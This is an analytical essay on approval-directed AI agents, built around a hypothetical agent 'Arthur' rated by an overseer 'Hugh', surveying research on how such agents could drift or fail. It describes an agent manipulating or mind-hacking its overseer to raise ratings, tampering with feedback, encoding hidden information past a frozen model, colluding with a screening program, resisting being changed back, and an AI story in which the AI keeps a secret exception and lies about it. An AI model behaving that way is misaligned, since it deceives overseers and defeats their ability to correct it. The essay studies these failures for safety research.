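Suppose Hugh is bored and rates everything after a quick glance. Christiano expects an apathetic overseer to produce a half-hearted agent, whose faults people would soon notice. This is plausible for book orders, where a careless rating leads to a bad order. But one careless rating of a self-modification could lead Arthur to remove its approval rule. If Hugh gives 0.70 to anything that sounds technical, he might give 0.70 to the profit goal, described as "an upgrade to the objective module", and to everything else on the list. Like Everitt and colleagues'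 ignorant agent, Arthur would then have no reason to keep or drop its rule, and a small error in its predictions could decide which it does.

The resulting profit maximiser would be fully committed to maximising profit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that when human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an instrumental incentive to modify that enforcement. Hugh might therefore have trouble noticing or correcting his mistake. One reply is that the real Hugh's boredom may not matter, because Arthur goes by what Hugh would say after long consideration. But if Arthur learned from ratings Hugh gave while bored, it will predict what a bored Hugh would say.

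A careful overseer might also end approval direction because a goal-directed successor would be more capable. In the chess example, Hugh's limited understanding makes Arthur a weaker player, because Arthur wouldn't play a winning queen sacrifice if Hugh couldn't see that it won. But if programs built to win keep beating approval-directed ones, Hugh can see that from tournament results without understanding the moves. If he wants to win, he then has a good reason to approve of turning Arthur into a program built to win.

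That would be harmless in chess, but businesses and governments have similar reasons to want AI that is better than they are. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that a superintelligent agent doesn't have to be goal-directed, but thinks economic efficiency would quite likely make it so by default. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety and decision theory, commented that competition might make the alternatives approximate goal-directed agents anyway. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient, and hoped that people could convince the relevant actors of the danger. He admitted that some might underestimate the danger, or build such systems anyway because they were in a race.

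Salib's self-improving AI would hesitate to build a successor that might not share its goals. Arthur has no goal of that kind to lose, so it would hesitate only if Hugh did. Arthur's stability therefore depends, as Shah's reply does, on overseers seeing the danger in time.

Hugh might disapprove of approval-maximising itself, because a search for the highest rating tends to find actions he has overrated. He might then prefer Christiano's alternative, an agent whose internal steps are also approval-directed. Suppose Hugh gives 0.20 to every action that leaves the maximising rule in place and 0.90 to replacing it with that design. Arthur then makes the replacement, which is the last action it chooses by maximising approval.

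Christiano says that a system made of approval-directed parts isn't the same as a single approval-directed agent, since the system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He also calls this a feature, so he evidently doesn't mind if Arthur changes into something else that Hugh prefers. One difficulty is that Arthur chooses the replacement by the method Hugh distrusts. If Arthur compares a thousand possible designs, the one with the highest expected rating may well be one that Hugh has misjudged.

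Arthur would keep rewriting itself if Hugh kept changing his mind about its design and each new version still consulted him. Hugh might wish for more initiative whenever Arthur sticks closely to his ratings, and for more obedience whenever it shows initiative. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes recalls Yudkowsky's example of a customer with similarly circular preferences, who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap it back.

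### If dependence on the overseer is intended

Christiano replies that Arthur is meant to depend on Hugh in this way. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does what people would most approve of, and they don't have to decide on a response until the situation arises. If Hugh has thought carefully and wants a goal-directed successor, an Arthur that refused to become one would be overruling him, which approval direction was supposed to prevent.

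Christiano applied the same reasoning to a more alarming example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking apart its user's brain to learn everything it contains. He thought the user should approve of this only if the AI is justifiably very confident and the matter is urgent enough. Those are also the conditions under which the AI should do it. This is a good answer to the complaint that Arthur might do something shocking with Hugh's approval, provided that Hugh's standards for approving are as good as Christiano assumes. Christiano conceded that approval direction leaves the overseer to work out how a reasoner should allow for its own possible flaws.

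His reply also doesn't deal with the case where Hugh changes his mind too late. If Hugh approves of the profit goal on Tuesday, Arthur adopts it. If Hugh regrets this on Wednesday, Arthur's rule no longer takes his disapproval into account, and Arthur, now a profit maximiser, has Omohundro's reasons to resist being changed back. Hugh could reduce the risk by approving only of trial periods or successors that he can switch off, but he would have to think of this before approving the profit goal.

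Dai raised a broader version of this worry with Shah, arguing that approaches that keep humans in charge inherit human weaknesses, including drifting values and vulnerability to manipulation. Shah asked whether real humans could defer to idealised humans if they thought that was better. Dai answered that they might be corrupted before this was feasible, and he saw no way to recover except with an AI whose terminal goal was to defer to idealised humans. Shah agreed that such an AI could solve the problem, and that it wasn't clear whether an AI without goals could do something similar. But an AI with a goal of deferring to idealised humans would have a reason to protect that goal even if its designers had described those humans wrongly.

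## Whose approval counts when a change would alter the overseer?

Hugh came to favour the profit goal after reading a retailer's book. Suppose Arthur had recommended the book, knowing how it would change Hugh's mind. Hugh might have rated the recommendation 0.2 before he read the book and 0.9 afterwards. Arthur's rule is to take the action Hugh would rate most highly, but that doesn't settle which of these ratings to use. "The overseer" could mean:

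- Hugh as he is now, before the action has had any effect on him;
- Hugh as he will be after the action;
- Hugh as he would be on reflection, if he had learned more and thought about it at length.

These versions of Hugh will nearly always agree about an ordinary book order, but they disagree when the action changes Hugh or changes who does the rating.

Suppose Arthur can spend today either ordering books honestly or manipulating Hugh into approving of everything Arthur does. Hugh as he is now would rate the honest work 0.6 and the manipulation 0. After being manipulated, he would rate everything 1, including the manipulation. Arthur then works for ten more days, and Hugh rates honest work 0.6 on each day unless Arthur has manipulated him.

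| What Arthur maximises | Manipulate | Work honestly | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's rating, from Hugh as he is now | 0 | 0.6 | works honestly |
| the rating Hugh gives today's action afterwards | 1 | 0.6 | manipulates |
| today's rating plus the ten later ones | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 | manipulates |

In the second row, Arthur manipulates Hugh even though it has no interest in later days. Short-sightedness alone therefore doesn't prevent manipulation, and the rating must also come from a Hugh whom the action hasn't affected.

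*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of case by letting the AI's actions change the function a person uses to score them. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total after the third showing.

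Some evidence suggests that real users reward this sort of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The conversations may already have influenced the people who rated them, as in the second row of the table. The study mostly measured the potential for distortion, not actual harm, although some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later said they regretted it.

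### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent wireheads when it takes control of the signal meant to measure its success. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) splits this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem affects agents that predict their reward and try to increase it, since they gain by hacking whatever produces it. Observation-utility agents avoid this problem by scoring plans with their current utility function.

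But if the designers want the agent to serve people, that utility function must include some measure of how much a person likes the plan, and the agent can usually manipulate this. If the function measures how pleased Hugh is, for example, a plan to drug Hugh scores well even under the present function. Demski calls this the hard problem and treats approval direction as an answer to it. An approval-directed agent looks for the individual action that the human approves of, rather than planning to increase approval overall, which puts the human inside the loop that chooses actions.

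In his 2026 essay on approval-directed agents, Byrnes compares brainwashing a human to rewriting a utility function. A plan to rewrite the utility function scores low under the current one, and a human who hasn't yet been brainwashed likewise gives a low rating to a plan to brainwash him.

Demski thought this introduced two main difficulties. One is how to trust the learned stand-in for Hugh, since the agent follows it even where Hugh would disagree. If the stand-in rates an unfamiliar kind of manipulation 0.9, Hugh's own rating of 0 has no effect. Sharma and colleagues found something like this in a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

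The other difficulty is competing with systems that plan ahead, since Arthur can only use methods that Hugh can judge, as in Byrnes's nanotechnology example. This limit comes from the same feature as the protection, so it would be hard to remove the limit without losing the protection.

### Ratings that arrive later

In Christiano's learning-from-examples design, Arthur predicts ratings that Hugh may enter after the action. This looks like the dangerous case in the second row of the table, but Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings.

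A commenter objected that Arthur resembled one-step AIXI, a version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, and asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that would "mindhack" him into giving high ratings. Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways: it determines which action Hugh is rating, and it can change Hugh himself. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only the first.

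In his example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 above X. Suppose Hugh originally rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. One-step AIXI would get 0.7 by doing X and 0.6 by doing Y, so it does X. Arthur compares how the same version of Hugh would rate both actions. Hugh would rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6 if he is unaffected, and 0.7 and 0.8 if he is affected, so Arthur does Y in either case.

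This works because X shifts all the ratings equally. Suppose instead that Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. An ordinary Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.8 and hacking 0, but a hacked Hugh would rate them 0 and 1. Arthur has to predict which Hugh will enter the ratings, and that depends on what Arthur does. If Arthur thinks it will hack him with probability q, the expected ratings are

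doing nothing: 0.8(1 − q), hacking: q.

Hacking has the higher expected rating when q is above about 0.44. So Arthur hacks Hugh if it is sure it will, and doesn't if it is sure it won't. Christiano accepted that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, and said that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine which belief it held. His original claim was therefore too strong. Arthur has no reason to create a hacked Hugh, but if it expects one, it has a reason to do what the hacked Hugh would want.

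Christiano relied more on two other protections. The first was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. The commenter pointed out that this depends on what Arthur learns to treat as a single step, since one command could start a network attack that runs for months. The second was to have Hugh rate each action as he would if it hadn't happened, which amounts to relying on the judgment of Hugh as he is now.

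### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues built a technical version of this protection, called decoupled approval. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the human to rate the other, called the query. It then adjusts the policy using only that rating.

Suppose the human rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next rating. Standard training would reinforce tampering, because the program receives a 5 after it tampers and a 1 after it works. Under decoupled approval, if the program tampers a fraction p of the time, queries about working get an average rating of 1 + 5p and queries about tampering get 5p. Working's average rating is 1 higher however often the program tampers.

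The general proof is short. Write π(k | s) for the probability of drawing query k in state s, δ(s, k) for the human's true approval of it, and c for whatever the tampering adds. The average adjustment to the policy is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)],

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. This direction averages to zero over all the queries, and c doesn't depend on the query, so c has no effect on average.

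Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
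| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often tampering happens by accident. Learning from immediate approval removed most of the tampering by itself, since the agent stopped looking for blocks and only tampered when it came across them. Decoupling removed nearly all the rest. A second pair of approval-based algorithms showed the same pattern, with tampering falling from 26% to 12%. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. These results support Demski's view that changing how an agent gets its feedback works better than trying to list everything it must not do.

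However, the approval in these experiments came from a fixed neural network, and the agent could only corrupt the record of its ratings. Manipulating a person is different, because someone who has been talked into approving of a plan tends to rate that plan higher, not everything. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in this way "self-aggrandizing", and acknowledge that they break the proof's assumption. If tampering adds 5 only to the rating of tampering, queries about it average 5p while queries about working stay at 1, so the agent learns to tamper more once p is above 0.2. Similarly, in Christiano's design, an agent that already hacks often enough learns to hack more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to others.

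Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found another way for the influence to return. In *MONA*, they tested a related scheme in which a frozen AI model finishes the task and the final score serves as approval for the first step. In a test involving loan applications, the agent in training learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model learned the nationality from the tone and used it. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying it out. Their own method removes the agent's incentive to influence future ratings, but they note that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the person rating its current action.

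Getting Hugh's rating before the action doesn't solve this, because he has to look at the proposal to rate it. Christiano warns in a later essay on Arbital that a system might optimise its proposals so that merely viewing them distorts the human's judgement. He adds that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

### Replacing Hugh

Christiano wanted people to be able to change the overseer on purpose, for instance by replacing Hugh with a more capable one. Under the first reading, Hugh as he is now decides whether to hand over the role. If he does, his successor's ratings count from then on instead of his.

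A commenter on the essay pointed out that a manipulator could much more easily talk Hugh into a single handover than influence every decision he makes. The commenter suggested also requiring an outside observer's consent, but admitted that this only gives the manipulator more people to persuade.

Christiano gave Hugh only a few hours to reflect. Longer reflection would give Hugh time to see through a persuasive stranger, but it could also change his priorities. In the original essay on Arbital, Christiano hoped to reach more powerful and unusual overseers gradually, because people can predict small changes more easily and get help from AI assistants with each one.

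When Arthur learns from examples, the reflective Hugh also has to be a real person. If he spends a week consulting AI systems before giving a verdict, as Christiano suggested, he isn't free of influence either.

Designers might also specify the wrong overseer by accident. Christiano points out that this overseer, if rational, would approve of whatever looks reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the mistake and correct it, and the overseer would lose its influence. Arthur would predict this and behave well for as long as Hugh could still correct the mistake. Hugh would learn very little from months of good behaviour, since he would see the same behaviour if he had specified the overseer correctly.

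Christiano didn't think this was a major problem, because a botched description of Hugh probably won't happen to describe another mind of similar ability and will more likely fail harmlessly. He listed a few exceptions, mostly obscure, that apply when Arthur learns from examples. Arthur might believe it is in a simulation run by somebody who wants to manipulate it. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that mimics them in order to influence Arthur.

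His reassurance is reasonable for programming errors, but it doesn't cover a manipulator who persuades Hugh to hand over the role of overseer. The manipulator is a wrong overseer who is at least as capable as Hugh and has good reason to approve of harmless-looking actions until Hugh stops checking.

### The trouble with today's Hugh

Relying on Hugh's current judgment gives the best protection against manipulation, but it assumes that he is already a good judge. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist before the AI arrives, he rates conspiracy theories +100, and an agent guided by his current ratings will keep showing them to him.

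The present overseer may also approve of a change that his later self will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that follows Derek's initial wishes encourages him. Once he is a poet, he scores his life at −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

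Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences an AI should serve, and find flaws in all of them. Serving a person's final preferences gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate them, because their earlier views don't count. Choosing one privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have on reflection, means somebody must first decide which set is correct. The most cautious option allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing.

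These results don't rule out using Hugh as he is now, but they show that the choice is partly moral. A person's present preferences may deserve priority even when they are mistaken, and we won't settle that question with better mathematics.

Hugh may also change without Arthur choosing to change him. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that the job requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue, and their skills fade as they use the automation. If developers then train the agents on these approvals, the poor judgement becomes part of the next system. This is a position paper, and it presents the feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has yet measured. If the paper is right, having today's Hugh rate each action wouldn't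 prevent the decline, because no single request is a manipulation that he would want to reject.

### Pride as a model

Byrnes thinks people already do something like approval direction when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because Hugh, whom he greatly admires, prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and this puts him off. It doesn't matter that the real Hugh would be impressed later, because Alex is responding to how he imagines Hugh would judge the plan now.

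Byrnes admits that Alex might still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons, but says some people stay true to their self-image even when they are sure nobody will ever find out. The admired person doesn't have to be an expert, or even real. A string theorist can draw pride from the imagined approval of a cartoon character who knows no physics. This suggests that a stand-in could judge whether conduct is honest without understanding the work, although it couldn't judge whether the work was good.

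Wei Dai objected that he didn't see how to ground this sort of approval, since there is no feedback to correct the imagined Hugh if he comes to approve of something bad. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for building safe AI and only wanted to understand how a brain does this.

Dai's objection is serious because the imagined Hugh is protected from manipulation by being cut off from the real one. Designers could regularly update Arthur's stand-in for Hugh using the real Hugh's ratings. Arthur wouldn't try to corrupt those updates as long as the current stand-in rated such plans badly. But if the real Hugh had grown tired and careless in the meantime, the updates would make the stand-in careless too.

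## Can the overseer judge a proposed change, and a long series of them?

Even if nobody manipulates Hugh and he never gets tired, he may not understand a rewrite well enough to rate it. Few booksellers can read the code that orders their stock, and a rewrite that looks like a simple speed-up may do something else as well. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure for judging actions that a person couldn't judge alone. He said people could already write the code for it, though he didn't expect it to work very well yet.

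### One rewrite goes through the protocol

The procedure uses one learning algorithm, A, to propose actions and another, B, to look for faults in them. Suppose A proposes replacing the routine that searches the wholesalers' catalogues with one that runs twice as fast.

1. With 99% probability, the system carries out the proposal at once and nobody gets a score.
2. Otherwise B sees the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B lets it pass, B scores 0 and the system carries it out.
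3. If B challenges it, the proposal goes to Hugh. He can start up as many more approval-directed agents as he likes to find possible faults and weigh them up.
4. Scores run from −1 to 1. Hugh gives A either 1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B either 1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system drops the challenged proposal, and A makes a new one.

A learns only from the proposals Hugh scores, so it learns to propose whatever he would score highly if he reviewed it. Hugh's helpers follow the same procedure, except that B checks everything they do.

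B might notice that the faster routine also changes how Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings. One of the helpers could run both versions on last year's orders and show Hugh where the predictions differ. Hugh would then give A a score of −1 and B a score of 1.

Skipping most checks makes sense for book orders, because Arthur places thousands of them and each review teaches A about similar ones. But Arthur might rewrite its approval rule only once, and 99 times out of 100 the system would do it unchecked. Hugh could send every rewrite through the stricter version that his helpers use. He would then be relying on B to speak up. If B thinks there is a probability p that Hugh will call a challenge appropriate, its expected score for challenging is

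p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which beats the 0 it gets for silence only if p is above one half. So if Hugh rewards only the challenges that turn out to be right, B will say nothing about a rewrite that has a 40% chance of being a disaster. As with the bridge, Hugh should go by what was known at the time, and reward any challenge to a risk that was worth checking.

### What Hugh and his helpers must be able to do

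Christiano hoped that three things would hold:

- **Explicability:** AI systems can explain why they want to do something nearly as well as they can choose what to do.
- **Efficacy:** With help from other approval-directed agents, Hugh can evaluate a proposal as if he were as smart as they are.
- **Soundness:** A can't learn to find bad proposals that are immune to criticism, such as one that damages Hugh's judgement when he looks at it.

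He called the first a tall order, because it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain why a particular motor command suits the situation. Hugh can at least judge a drone by watching it fly. Christiano says explanations are only a challenge where a demonstration isn't enough, either because people can't tell whether the AI succeeded, the task takes very long, or the demonstration would let the AI interfere with the evaluation. A rewrite of Arthur can have all three problems. A fault in how Arthur predicts ratings might not show for years, and by then the faulty Arthur would be helping Hugh evaluate the rewrite.

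Hugh can improve the evaluation by running it, seeing which attacks succeed and fixing the weaknesses, but he can learn this way only from attacks he can recover from. B can expose a lie that A tells him, but if A breaks into his computer and registers his approval before he has consulted B, he may not get another chance. Christiano once recommended having a slightly less intelligent program, C, screen everything that A and B produced. He withdrew the recommendation after realising that A and B might implicitly communicate with C, and said the episode might be a "bad omen of surprises to come".

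The whole system also has to be competitive. Christiano would count the approach as a success if an approval-directed agent could do every task that people can automate, at not much more than the same cost and in a way the operator likes. For example, if an AI could design a rocket to make more paperclips, people should be able to get the same rocket design without unwanted side effects. Having B check every rewrite would take more work than checking a sample, but Hugh can probably manage it if rewrites are rare.

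### The number of candidates

Suppose the evaluation is very good, and only one possible rewrite in 10,000 is harmful but persuasive enough to be rated above every sound one. Arthur draws n candidates at random and proposes the highest-rated one. The chance that the n candidates include at least one of these harmful rewrites is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Candidates Arthur compares | Chance of including a harmful, overrated one |
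|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If there is such a candidate, Arthur proposes it, so these are also the chances that he proposes a harmful rewrite. Hugh judges equally well in every row. The figures are made up, and real candidates would resemble one another more than random draws do, but Hugh would still need to judge more reliably as Arthur's search became more powerful.

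This is why Carey's objection about extreme options is hard to answer. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that a decent predictor would notice a comically bad guess about what people endorse, covers only errors that look absurd. A rewrite that slightly changes how Arthur weighs uncertain ratings doesn't look absurd, and Hugh may never have thought about how Arthur should weigh them.

Carey contrasted optimising with quantilising, which means sampling from a known range of human actions. Arthur could take the changes that human programmers might propose, rank them by predicted rating, and pick one at random from the top 1%. If one in 10,000 of the programmers' changes is harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 1%, even if Hugh overrates every harmful change, and however many candidates Arthur looks at. But Arthur will rarely find a rewrite much better than a good programmer's.

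Another commenter suggested that Arthur keep track of how hard it has searched. It would assume that any rating might be an overestimate and therefore propose fewer alternatives, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they test more hypotheses on the same data. Arthur would treat even Hugh's real answer only as evidence of his "true" approval. But to set the right limit on proposals, Arthur would need to know how often Hugh is fooled, which it can't learn from Hugh's own records.

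### Approving of how Arthur thinks

Christiano's remedy was to have Hugh's approval govern the search itself. In the version on Arbital, Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. Hugh might give a high rating to "find out which part of the catalogue search is slowest" and a low one to "generate 100,000 rewrites and keep the one Hugh would like most". Arthur would then never run the search that finds Hugh's mistakes. *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of an agent looking for unknown security holes that would let it get the maximum score. Hugh would disapprove of that line of thought, so an agent whose thinking followed his approval wouldn't pursue it.

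This is easy to build on a small scale. Christiano had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could then have chosen the method, or requested more labels when its predictions were uncertain.

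Building a whole mind this way is much harder. Arthur can't check every low-level step, so some routines must run unchecked, and in a modern system most of them would come from training. The usual training methods adjust the system's internals to whatever produces the desired output. Even if Arthur never searches for ways to fool Hugh, its training may already have done so. Christiano left open whether user feedback could adjust the internal processes directly.

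He also had no theory of how the parts combine. He wasn't sure how to state the properties the whole system should have, or how they would follow from the properties of its parts. Suppose Hugh approves of skipping the check on orders under £50, because they're hardly worth his time. He also approves of splitting large orders between several wholesalers, because the books arrive sooner. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they let Arthur spend any amount unchecked by splitting it into orders under £50.

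### Why Arthur can't prove that its successor is safe

Approved rewrites can combine badly in the same way, even if they are months apart. Hugh might therefore approve a successor only if Arthur can prove that everything it does will be safe. A result in logic called Löb's theorem makes such a proof very difficult.

Suppose Arthur reasons within a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Arthur can't check the successor's actions one by one, since the reason for building it is that it will think of things Arthur can't. It needs a general argument:

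1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Arthur can't establish the second step. Löb's theorem covers any system that includes basic arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T can already prove P itself. In symbols, with □P standing for "T proves P":

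if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

So if T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. For Arthur, P is "this action is safe". Arthur can trust the successor's proof of P only if it could have proved P without the successor's help.

Arthur could trust a successor that used a weaker system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could in turn trust only one that used an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

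### Christiano's case for delegating the problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on this problem for years. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano doubted that it was especially important for safety, because an agent doesn't need a proof if it has a good estimate.

An AI that shared our values and estimated things as well as we do would estimate the value of building a particular successor like anything else, without predictably guessing too high or too low. People have no proof that their own reasoning is sound either, but they trust it because it has worked before. Christiano thought an AI should treat its own past judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. He concluded that people could safely leave the problem to the first AI that reasoned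 as well as they do.

One worry about delegating is that the first AI might mistake a valid way of reasoning for an error and design successors that also reject it. Christiano replied that an effective reasoner will come to accept whatever ways of reasoning lead to correct predictions, as people seem to have done.

He also thought that the series of changes would be short. Ten improvements of 30% multiply to

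1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8,

so after ten such changes an AI would be more than 13 times as good at designing AI, and the original safety work would be obsolete. At most, he argued, people should worry about tens of changes, and talk of billions is misleading. The difference matters a great deal. If each change has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% for ten changes, but 99.996% for a thousand.

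Saving up small improvements until they add up to 30% doesn't slow the AI much. At worst, it works at about 77% (1/1.3) of the speed it could have had. Meanwhile, the old version can watch the new one at work. Christiano also thought the most worrying kind of bug was rare, since it would have to change what the program pursued and give it a reason to hide this, while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended.

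However, he said that bugs are most dangerous in computer security, because attackers look for them, and that AI design generally has no such adversary. This seems wrong for an agent like Arthur, because choosing the highest-rated rewrite amounts to looking for Hugh's mistakes. The risk therefore depends on how many rewrites Arthur considers, even if it installs only a few. If it compares 1,000 candidates for each of ten packages, it examines 10,000 to install ten, and by the earlier arithmetic it has a 63% chance of coming across a harmful one that fools Hugh.

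Christiano's argument also starts from an AI that shares our values. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, and its stability comes from Hugh. If Hugh is unsure and delegates the problem to Arthur, Arthur will still do whatever it expects Hugh to approve of.

### A ravine or a balance beam

By 2017, Christiano had a more general argument, which allows for changes that go slightly wrong. It concerns corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction and shutdown and help the overseer notice and repair errors.

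Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what the overseer wants, the successors will inherit the distortion, and each may add more. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of these preferences, it knows that the overseer would want that idea improved. An agent that is close enough to corrigible will therefore help people make it more corrigible. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction. He compared a series of AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam as most people imagined.

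A simple model shows how much this would help. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of size d, and Hugh and Arthur together remove a fraction c of the error that was already there. The error after rewrite t + 1 is then

e(t + 1) = (1 − c) e(t) + d.

Without correction, the error grows to 100d after 100 rewrites. If Hugh and Arthur remove half of it each time, it never exceeds 2d, however long the series continues. This works only if the error stays small enough for Arthur to keep helping, and only for errors that they can find.

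Simple software is easy to correct. *On corrigibility and its basin* (Hobson, 2022) starts with trivial programs and builds up to one that runs Python scripts. A commenter, Evan R. Murphy, observed that corrigibility isn't a narrow target for software in general. Another commenter, on a post by Byrnes, compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that reprograms itself when it receives the right radio message. Engineers can replace nearly any awkward program they have sent, but if they send one that doesn't work at all, the probe won't respond to any later message.

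Christiano accepted that some small changes would be like that, and said the task was to design agents so that likely changes kept them in the ravine. He thought this would be much harder with an AI that cooperated only because it shared the overseer's long-term values, since even a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries.

Yudkowsky feared that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it was more intelligent and behave in extreme and unforeseen ways. Christiano expected people to supervise the AI's reasoning steps as it learned to reason, so corrigibility would shape how it thought rather than being a principle for it to reconsider. This reply relies on people being able to supervise those steps, so it has the same unsolved problems as internal approval direction. Christiano also granted that learned corrigibility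 wouldn't be adequate protection if the learning itself went wrong.

### Steps that Hugh prefers one at a time

A reader of the 2017 essay objected that a series of good steps can still end badly. The reader argued that to show an act-based agent is safe, one would have to prove that no chain of steps, each preferable to staying put, leads from the present world to a terrible one, such as a world where all humans have become paperclips. The reader didn't think such a proof was realistic.

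If Hugh were well informed and his standards were fixed and consistent, no such chain could exist. He would prefer each state to the one before it, and would therefore prefer B to A. So a chain to B requires Hugh to misjudge a step, have circular preferences, or change his standards along the way.

Suppose each rewrite of Arthur saves Hugh an hour a week but makes him 5% less likely to notice Arthur's mistakes. Each time, Hugh looks at the hour saved and decides it's a good trade. After 20 rewrites, he will notice only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the mistakes he would have noticed at the start. He might never have agreed to this all at once, and he is now less able to see that it was a bad idea.

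Arthur would warn Hugh if it expected him to approve of the warning. Hugh can also ask for each new version to be compared with the first one as well as the latest. Byrnes considered a similar safeguard for his own values. He imagined storing a copy of his mind from 2020, waking it up now and then to see what his later self was doing, and letting it undo any changes it thought harmful. He didn't rule out that something like this could work. But the copy wouldn't know anything he had learned since 2020, so it might also undo improvements.

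### The supervisor's best friend

Byrnes tested Christiano's basin argument with a story about a corrigible AI that keeps studying its supervisor so that it can serve her better. The AI realises how deeply she cares about her best friend, and starts to care about the friend too. It is horrified by the thought of the supervisor ever trying to hurt the friend, so it resolves to do whatever the supervisor wants except in that case. The case will probably never arise, but if the supervisor later tells the AI to obey her no matter what, it will keep this seemingly harmless exception and lie about it.

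Byrnes called this a made-up, anthropomorphic story, and said the basin argument seemed to come from one too. Shah replied that the story was a case of goal drift, which can happen to any goal. For example, an AI trained to make money might decide it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, modify itself to enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. Shah thought the AI in Byrnes's story had gone wrong because it falsely believed the supervisor would always care about her friend.

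Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but said that the basin was supposed to solve it. He also denied that the AI had believed anything false. In his account, it had learned something new about people, which interacted with its existing instincts and shifted its goals a little. It then had no wish to shift them back.

Shah expected an AI to get better at keeping its goals as it became more intelligent, just as an adult can avoid buttons they know would scramble their brain, while a toddler would soon press one. Byrnes answered that an AI might become dangerous before it became that careful. This seems to be their main disagreement, and neither had evidence about whether the danger or the care would come first.

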